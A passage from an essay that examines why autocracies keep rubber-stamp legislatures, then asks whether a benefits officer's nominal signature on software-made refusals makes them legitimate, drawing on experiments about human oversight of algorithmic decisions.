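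The causation could partly run the other way, because a ruler who falls in his second year may not have had time to found a party or hold an election. The 22 rulers who allowed no parties where the model predicted several lasted less than two years on average, so their early fall may explain why they had no legislature. The study also counts a ruling party even in a country with no legislature, which makes it hard to isolate the legislature's own effect.

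A seat can also be a reward. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, found that more than 500 delegates to China's Congress of 2008–2012 were heads of companies. He compared companies represented in the Congress with a weighted group of others whose finances had been similar beforehand. A seat was worth an extra 1.5 percentage points in returns and 3 to 4 percentage points in operating profit margin each year.

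Most of the gain came from the reputation that a seat brought, with less coming from influence over policy. Companies with similar finances could still have different political connections, and those connections might explain both the seat and the profits. But if Truex is right, his finding supports the idea that legislatures buy loyalty and weakens Gandhi and Przeworski's explanation of how they do it. They thought a ruler needed a legislature mainly to make policy concessions, because he could distribute favours without one. The delegates Truex studied seem to have received a valuable favour without much say over policy.

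### Keeping watch on the ruler

A ruler who grants a favour can usually take it back. Boix and Svolik's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) uses a formal game to argue that this makes sharing power under autocracy harder than theories of buying off rivals assume. A dictator promises his allies, such as generals and regional bosses, a share of the benefits of ruling. No court can make him keep the promise, so his allies can punish him only by overthrowing him.

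In their model, an ally who stays loyal receives b if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who joins a challenger receives θ, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. If the ally puts the chance of failure at p, he will rebel when

θ > p(b + r)

Suppose b is 4, r is 6 and the rebellion has an even chance of succeeding. The ally will then rebel only if the challenger offers more than 5. If the ruler keeps the ally's share for himself, b falls to zero and the ally will rebel for any offer above 3. So a ruler who knows a rival is offering 4 has a good reason to give his allies their share. But if nine rebellions in ten would fail, even a cheated ally would want more than 5.4, so the ruler could ignore the same rival and keep everything.

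The allies also have to know whether the ruler is cheating. In a bad year there may be nothing to share, and an ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether the treasury is empty or the ruler is lying. If the allies always accept a bad year as an excuse, the ruler can use it every year, but if they never accept it, a recession can bring down a ruler who kept his word. Regular meetings with known rules help the allies learn more about the government's affairs and see when the ruler breaks the rules.

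Boix and Svolik conclude that these institutions work only while the allies could plausibly rebel, and that a ruler who becomes strong enough will abandon them. One of their cases is the Politburo, the small committee that led the Soviet Communist Party. As Stalin's power grew in the 1930s, he increasingly made decisions with a few favourites, and its formal meetings became rare. Boix and Svolik also find that leaders with power-sharing institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns.

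This explanation fits a politburo better than a large parliament. Nearly 3,000 delegates who meet for two weeks a year probably cannot notice that money is missing the way a dozen men who meet every week and read secret papers can.

### Complaints from the provinces

Large assemblies may be more useful for telling the ruler what is going wrong. People in a dictatorship have reason to hide bad news, and officials have reason not to pass it on. Melanie Manion surveyed thousands of members of China's local congresses for *Information for Autocrats* (2015) and found that many worked to get roads, schools and other public goods for their districts. Local congresses have occasionally refused approval. In 2001 the congress of Shenyang, a large north-eastern city, rejected the city court's annual report during a corruption scandal.

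Truex found something similar at the national level in his book *Making Autocracy Work* (2016). Delegates took up their constituents' concerns on everyday matters but avoided political reform, a pattern he calls "representation within bounds". He says in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Two Sessions, Many Implications* that 3,000 people with eight days to make 100 decisions cannot have a meaningful debate. He still considers the Congress one of the few official channels through which people can bring grievances to the party.

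Delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly can complain more publicly. Twice a year they question ministers for two days, and parts of the sessions are televised. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) describes a delegate who asked about telephone customers who had been overcharged but could not prove it. The minister failed to answer. When the delegate asked again, the minister admitted he had no information and asked the other delegates to send him details.

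Malesky and colleagues tested what happens when the public can follow such exchanges more closely. In 2010 they worked with VietnamNet, a popular online newspaper, to create web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates. The pages carried transcripts and scorecards showing how many questions each delegate had asked and how many were critical. Another 318 delegates had no page. Such publicity tends to make politicians in democracies work harder, but the researchers suspected that it might silence Vietnamese delegates, because the party tolerates criticism only as long as it does not stir up the public.

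On average, the pages did not change how many questions delegates asked or how critical they were. But in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, where more people could read the pages (there were about eight internet subscriptions per 100 residents), delegates with pages asked about one question fewer than the comparison group, after allowing for how active each had been in the previous session. The critical share of their questions also fell by about 12 percentage points more than the comparison group's. At the next election, delegates with pages were about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats, mainly because officials did not renominate them. The researchers found no sign that voters had turned against them.

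The evidence that publicity silenced delegates is weaker than the random selection makes it look. The researchers could randomly assign web pages but not internet access, and delegates from the two big cities may differ from others in many ways. The drop in renominations was significant only at the 10 per cent level. In the World Bank paper *Sunshine works*, Anderson (2013) argues that the results predict a net benefit from transparency. He finds a positive effect under the conditions in which more than 80 per cent of delegates work, but it is too small to distinguish from zero. In one of the original estimates, the effect on the number of questions is positive in provinces with fewer than about 1.5 subscriptions per 100 residents and negative above that.

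Voters may also matter more than the first experiment suggested. In *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*, Malesky, Todd and Tran (2022) told delegates what their constituents wanted, then reminded some of the coming election and others of the party leadership's instruction to reflect constituents' views. Delegates who received the information spoke more, but of the two reminders, only the one about the election made a difference. Officials vet the candidates in Vietnamese elections, but there are more candidates than seats, so a delegate can lose.

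### Quarrels between ministries

In Russia, delegates sometimes take sides in disputes between government ministries. The government rarely loses a vote in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, yet its bills often change there. The political scientist Ben Noble argued in *Authoritarian Amendments* (2020) that many of these changes come from disputes within the government. Ministries are supposed to agree on a bill before it reaches the Duma. A ministry that was overruled can ask friendly delegates to amend the bill before its second reading, and the Duma then passes the revised version by a large majority.

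Final votes in Russia's Duma can look like a rubber stamp even when an official with expertise and a reason to object has examined the bill and changed it. However, that scrutiny comes from a rival ministry, and it probably stops where the president has made up his mind. In March 2014, only one member of the Duma voted against annexing Crimea.

### Voting as a display of obedience

Some scholars think the public vote has a purpose of its own, which would explain why a ruler doesn't just sign the result himself once the useful work is done. Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) studies Syria under Hafez al-Assad, whose propaganda called him the country's "premier pharmacist", a claim hardly anyone believed. Wedeen argues that the regime benefited anyway, because people who repeat an obvious falsehood show that the regime can make them do it. They also become accomplices, and everyone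 watching learns that others will obey.

The Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel had described the same behaviour in his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*. A greengrocer puts a sign in his window saying "Workers of the world, unite!" He doesn't care about the slogan, and his customers don't read it. He displays it to show the authorities that he is obedient and wants to be left alone. If he takes it down, he will lose his job as manager. Havel thinks the authorities have to punish him, because one person who refuses shows everyone else that refusing is possible.

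Syria's People's Assembly put on a similar display when Assad died on 10 June 2000. The constitution required a president to be at least 40, and his son Bashar was 34. Within hours, the delegates had lowered the minimum to 34. They had nothing to examine and no real choice, but each could see that nobody else would object. Good Authority's *China just held its National People's Congress. Here are three key points* likens the Chinese Congress in some respects to American party conventions, where delegates also gather mainly to show unity.

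Even a few votes against a proposal spoil a display of obedience, but a ruler who wants information should welcome them. A regime can get both the display and the information by letting delegates complain during questions but expecting them to agree when they vote. The theory that these votes are rituals is hard to test because a unanimous vote looks the same whether the delegates are afraid, indifferent or convinced.

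### Two votes in Beijing and one in Hanoi

Votes that are not unanimous provide more evidence. In April 1992 the National People's Congress voted on the Three Gorges Dam, which would force more than a million people along the Yangtze to move. The count was 1,767 in favour and 177 against, with 664 abstaining and 25 not voting, so about a third of those present withheld their support. In March 2018 the Congress voted to abolish the two-term limit for China's president, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on. All but two of the 3,000 delegates voted for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Xi in office for the long haul, China touts its stability* (2018). The official count also included three abstentions and a spoiled ballot.

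The delegates had the formal power to refuse both times, but refusing was probably much more dangerous in 2018. Engineers and officials had argued about the dam for years, and a delegate could oppose it without opposing the country's leader, whereas a vote against ending term limits was a vote against Xi. The political climate had also changed. As late as 2013, about a quarter of delegates did not approve the annual report of China's highest court. The China Project takes later voting patterns as evidence that Xi has consolidated his authority, but says nobody knows how much they reflect coercion and how much genuine support.

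Despite the dissent in 1992, construction of the dam began two years later. Vietnamese delegates went further in June 2010, when they rejected the prime minister's proposal for a $56 billion high-speed railway. 38 per cent voted in favour, 42 per cent voted against and 20 per cent abstained. Malesky and colleagues report that the Assembly had never before rejected a measure sponsored by the prime minister or president. Like the dam, the railway was a costly project that delegates could criticise without questioning the party's right to rule. In November 2024 the Assembly approved a similar line, costing about $67 billion, by an overwhelming majority.

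### Do assemblies shape power or follow it?

Sceptics think scholars read too much into these bodies. According to a 2010 Carnegie Endowment commentary, a 1980 photograph of China's Congress, with leaders on the stage and smiling delegates raising their hands, could almost have been taken thirty years later. The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky argued more generally in 2014 that because rulers can create, redesign and close their own legislatures, a legislature may simply reflect how power is already divided. For example, if strong rulers both last longer and can safely allow parties, Gandhi and Przeworski would find that rulers with parties last longer even if the parties did nothing.

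In 1968, Brazil's generals showed how easily a ruler can remove an assembly that refuses its demands. They asked Congress to lift the immunity of a member they wanted to prosecute for insulting the armed forces in a speech. Congress refused, and the next day the generals closed it and gave themselves sweeping powers. Syria's assembly depended just as much on force for its survival. It never turned against Bashar al-Assad, and the new authorities dissolved it after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

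These cases are strong evidence that a legislature alone cannot restrain a determined ruler, but they do not show that it is useless to him. If Brazil's Congress had been useless to the generals, they would have had little reason to keep it open until 1968 or to reopen it the following year. The sceptics' argument also does not weaken the evidence that rulers use seats as rewards and learn of complaints through assemblies, because neither use requires delegates to have power over the ruler.

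### Spain in 1976 and the Soviet bloc in 1989

Some assemblies that had approved everything later voted to end the system that created them. Before the autumn of 1989, delegates to East Germany's Volkskammer had publicly split only once, in 1972, when 14 voted against legalising abortion and eight abstained. In October and November 1989, huge crowds protested, the ruling party replaced its leader and the Berlin Wall opened. On 1 December, the same delegates removed the party's claim to lead the country from the constitution. They had always had the power to do this, but the party could no longer punish them for using it, and the crowds might punish them for failing to.

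Czechoslovakia's Federal Assembly did the same two days earlier, after twelve days of protests and a general strike. On 29 December it unanimously elected Havel president. He had been in prison that May, and most of the deputies who voted for him had entered the assembly under communist rule. Their unanimity suggests that many were still siding with whoever had the most power.

In Poland the election rules changed first, when the government negotiated with the opposition movement Solidarity and agreed to a partly free election in June 1989. The communists kept 173 of the 460 seats in the lower house, short of a majority. Two small parties that had obediently supported them for four decades held 103 seats, and Solidarity won 161. In August the small parties changed sides, and parliament elected a prime minister from Solidarity by 378 votes to 4, with 41 abstentions. The new seat distribution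 made the small parties' votes decisive, but they could safely change sides only because the Soviet Union no longer seemed willing to send troops.

Spain's parliament, the Cortes, had approved General Franco's laws for more than thirty years. In November 1976, a year after his death, it voted by 425 to 59, with 13 abstentions, for a law that would replace it with a freely elected parliament. Many members were voting away their own seats. The formal power was again an old one, since a 1947 law had given the Cortes a part in changing the country's basic laws. But the king and his prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, wanted the reform, and the government had lobbied members hard, so the Cortes was still approving what the government put before it, as it always had.

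This supports the sceptics' view that such bodies follow power, but the formal approval may still have mattered. Because the Cortes approved the change, Suárez could dismantle Franco's system without breaking Franco's laws, and officers who had sworn to uphold those laws had a weaker excuse to intervene. Some attempted a coup anyway in February 1981, but most of the army obeyed the king, and the coup failed within a day.

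## Whether approval without scrutiny makes a decision legitimate

The vote in the Cortes helped Suárez because many soldiers and officials accepted it as lawful, whatever had persuaded its members to approve. The benefits officer's signature may affect claimants similarly. If they accept a refusal as rightful only because they wrongly believe an official read the file, their mistake gives the refusal perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy.

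In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber thought that no system of rule could rely for long on force or rewards alone, and that people also had to believe they ought to obey. They might believe this because of custom, because of a leader's extraordinary qualities, or because officials hold their posts under properly made rules. That explains why claimants might accept a signed letter. But if legitimacy required only belief, an agency could make its refusals legitimate by deceiving claimants well enough.

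The political theorist David Beetham raised a similar objection in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not just when people believe it is legitimate. For him, those in power must follow established rules, the rules must fit beliefs they share with the people they rule, and those people must show their consent. The officer follows the rules if the law lets her sign without scrutiny. But claimants and officials probably believe that whoever signs a refusal should know what is in the file. Consent is harder to judge, since a claimant who doesn't appeal may have misunderstood who decided.

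In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts to study what leads people to see authority as legitimate, and he interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more. Residents' views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Tyler also found that a chance to speak matters to people mainly if they believe the authority considers what they say. An official's signature can create that belief even if the official did not consider what they said.

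### How much human involvement people want

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how people's reactions to government decisions vary with how much of the work a human does. They recruited 1,598 Americans online and described three decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness and accuracy from one to seven, without knowing how any case had turned out.

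| Who decides | Average fairness | Average expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who uses software but always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the software alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Software alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The human who usually relied on the software closed about 80 per cent of the gap in rated fairness between the software and a human working alone, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the thorough reviewer significantly fairer than anyone else, so they did care how much the human did. But every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale, and the differences between them were small.

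Participants may have accepted the procedure with the less involved human partly because they expected it to be accurate. After controlling for expected accuracy, the researchers found that participants considered it slightly less fair than a human deciding alone, though the difference was only marginally significant. If claimants likewise expect a signed refusal to be more accurate than an unsigned one, they are mistaken when the signer catches no errors.

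A larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to judge decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm less fair than a human, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to an abstract of an earlier version (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), the researchers described the judge's review as either thorough or brief, and even a brief review closed the gap.

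The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals, perhaps because people with less reason to trust human judges find a judge's involvement less reassuring. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate.

Two other studies suggest the same. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated joint decisions by a human and an AI about as fair as human ones. A sample that small could easily miss a modest difference. Martin and Waldman, in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, asked about legitimacy directly and found that people considered algorithmic decisions more legitimate with a human in the loop.

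People may also value having a human involved who will never look at their case. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human decided after hearing the AI's suggestions than if the AI decided alone. The increase was nearly as large, at 25.7 points, if the AI first screened out some applicants and a human chose among the rest, although no human would see the applications that the AI rejected. Some job seekers may not have noticed this, because each system's description was only a few lines long.

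These job seekers valued human involvement about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent of qualified applicants. But their choices were hypothetical, and willingness to use a system is weak evidence that people accept it. On a five-point scale, they rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. A benefits claimant has even less choice, because she can't apply to another welfare office.

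Human involvement does not always make a decision seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment on loan decisions in which human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness, but letting people contest a decision raised it. The human in that experiment only supervised the algorithm, whereas the descriptions used by Wang and colleagues specified who made the decision. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the different result. If so, claimants may find "decided by" more reassuring than "reviewed by", even if the officer does the same thing in both cases.

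Whether people accept an automated decision also depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged algorithms and humans similarly at scheduling work but considered algorithms less fair at hiring. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found in five studies that consumers preferred AI to humans for upholding moral rules that others had set. They thought an AI was less likely to have ulterior motives. Claimants might therefore accept an automated check of their date of birth more readily than an automated judgement about a medical report.

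### When people learn that nobody looked

Participants in these experiments were told from the start how the procedure worked. The results therefore do not show how someone would react if she had believed in a careful review and then learned about the officer's one-minute quota. Many participants did not mind a brief review, so some claimants might not mind the quota. But a brief review is more than none, and the participants had nothing at stake.

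The reaction to a very different kind of signature suggests that people may care a great deal about whether an official attends to a matter personally. In 2004 it emerged that a machine had been signing US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's letters to the families of soldiers killed in action. Rumsfeld said he had written and approved the more than 1,000 letters, and that the machine had helped them reach families quickly. Some relatives still found the machine signatures insulting, and he promised to sign every future letter himself.

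Organisational psychologists use the term *pseudo voice* for asking employees' opinions with no intention of considering them. Their research suggests that employees who see through this speak up less and get into more conflicts. Yet people can value being heard even when they cannot affect the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand considered the procedure the fairest, and those who could not comment considered it the least fair. People may therefore mind having no influence less than being falsely promised it.

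### The case against blind approval

A refusal can leave a claimant without money for food, so she can reasonably expect somebody able to respond to her circumstances to consider them before the agency refuses her claim. On this view, the officer's signature gives her no more reason to accept the refusal than an unsigned letter would, because the officer considered nothing. If the agency presents the signature as a review, it also deceives her.

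Brennan-Marquez and colleagues help to explain the harm by separating whether a human controls a decision from whether one appears to. The two can differ in both directions, since some services that companies advertise as automated depend on hidden workers. The authors argue that such mismatches make it harder for individuals to decide how to deal with a system and for the public to govern automation. For example, a claimant who knew that software had refused her might look for a misread payslip. If she thought an official had judged her circumstances, she might spend her appeal describing her hardship and never mention the payslip. Voters who thought officials examined every claim would also have little reason to ask how accurate the software was.

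The officer does have the power to send files back, as the agency could point out. But she did not use her judgement, and claimants are likely to take her signature as a sign that she did.

Ben Green studied 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms and give governments a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company that made it kept its method secret. The court relied partly on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score.

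Green has stronger evidence that people oversee algorithms badly than that oversight policies lead governments to adopt bad algorithms, because nobody can observe what those governments would have done without the policies. The experiments by Chen and colleagues make the second claim more plausible. If adding a reviewer who does very little makes an algorithm look as fair as a judge, a government can easily reduce public opposition without improving the algorithm.

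Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. The welfare office would struggle to show that anyone can review a medical report in a minute, so it could not use the officer to justify the software unless it gave her more time. Public approval can also become a formality, as it does in parliaments that pass every bill. But claimants' groups and journalists could prepare for one hearing about the whole system, which they can't do for 420 separate signatures a day.

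### What survives when the signer reviews nothing

One defence of signing without scrutiny is that an official decision needs an author, a date and somebody with the legal authority to issue it. The date starts the time limit for an appeal. An officer can provide all this without opening the file. Similarly, when a court clerk stamps a claim "received", nobody takes the stamp to mean that the claim is sound.

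Courts may still refuse to treat an unread letter as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official produced a letter from a template without checking the result. The letter appeared to let an Australian taxpayer settle his debt, including interest, for about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office then asked for more interest. An appeal court held by two to one that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding. On that reasoning, the benefits officer's unread refusals might not be valid decisions unless a statute said otherwise.

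A legislature can solve that problem without requiring a signature. German law lets authorities send automated notices with no signature or name on them. In Britain, some tribunals cancelled automatic penalties for late tax returns because no individual officer had imposed them. Parliament confirmed in 2020 that the tax authority could impose such penalties by computer.

The British penalties also support another defence, that public approval of the whole system can make a decision legitimate. A taxpayer can see the deadline, check the date of her return and appeal if she was in hospital. Most people would probably accept such a penalty even though nobody considered her case first. This is a good objection to the view that someone must consider each case before any serious decision. The argument is less convincing for a refusal that depends on a medical report, because the claimant may find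 it much harder to see what went wrong and may go hungry while she waits for her appeal.

Approval of the system and a working appeal may make the refusals legitimate, but the officer's signature adds nothing to either. It may weaken the appeal, since claimants who trust the signature are less likely to appeal. Wang and colleagues note that a nominal human gives applicants nothing to invoke. Applicants can invoke a right to have a human reconsider a rejection, and this right made job seekers 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system. The effect was almost the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The researchers think people may value such rights partly for their own sake, though applicants might also have doubted that appeals would work in an error-prone system.

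The remaining defence is that human judgement matters even if it does not reduce errors overall. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, bases this on *individual justice*, the principle that each case deserves a decision on its own merits. Software applies general rules or patterns, so it may be unable to account for an unforeseen circumstance that a human can recognise as important.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, disputes that people should have a general right to a human decision. Humans also generalise from past cases, and their reasoning can be as biased and as hard to inspect as a machine's. He proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a *well-calibrated* machine decision. Roughly, a system is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For example, if it gives each claimant in a group a 10 per cent chance of qualifying, about one in ten of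 them should qualify.

The two positions differ most on unusual cases. A system can be well calibrated across thousands of claims and still be wrong about a woman whose circumstances the form does not cover. Binns's argument supports letting a person hear her case. A defender of Huq could reply that officers who make exceptions will also make mistakes, and may favour claimants who argue well. An office could partly settle this by measuring how often its officers' exceptions are justified.

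Neither argument supports signing without scrutiny. Individual justice requires the officer to use her judgement, and Huq's alternative does not require an officer. That leaves the view that a human shows respect simply by taking part. The reaction to Rumsfeld's letters counts against this view, because he had taken part by approving the text. The families seem to have wanted his attention, and the benefits officer gives claimants almost none of hers.

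### An honest label for the officer

"Issuing officer" would be an accurate title for the benefits officer, because she has the authority to issue refusals and each one takes effect on the date she signs it. "Reviewer" would be misleading, and so would "overseer", because Gaube and colleagues define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control.

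The agency could state in each letter that software assessed the claim and that nobody checked the result. It could list the facts that led to the refusal and explain how to have the case reconsidered by someone with the time and power to change the refusal. It would name the officer as the person who issued the letter. In the EU, the agency would also be admitting that the refusal was a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

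The agency might lose little public acceptance by being honest. In the experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, participants rated software alone only 0.2 points less fair than a human who usually relied on it. The agency could also regain some acceptance by treating claimants better. In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, a study of 4,250 participants, Henning and Langenbach found that giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that letting people present their case to the AI and making its decisions easier to understand narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges.

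The job seekers' choices suggest that a meaningful explanation and an appeal could together replace what a nominal reviewer provides. The explanation was worth 12.8 percentage points and the appeal 15.6, a total of 28.4, compared with 27.2 for involving a human. The total is only a rough guide, because features may be worth more or less in combination, and the researchers described the appeal without mentioning delay or effort.

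A real appeal would take more staff time than a signature does. If one in ten of the day's 420 claimants asked for a 20-minute review, the agency would need two officers, but it would need twenty to review every refusal that thoroughly.
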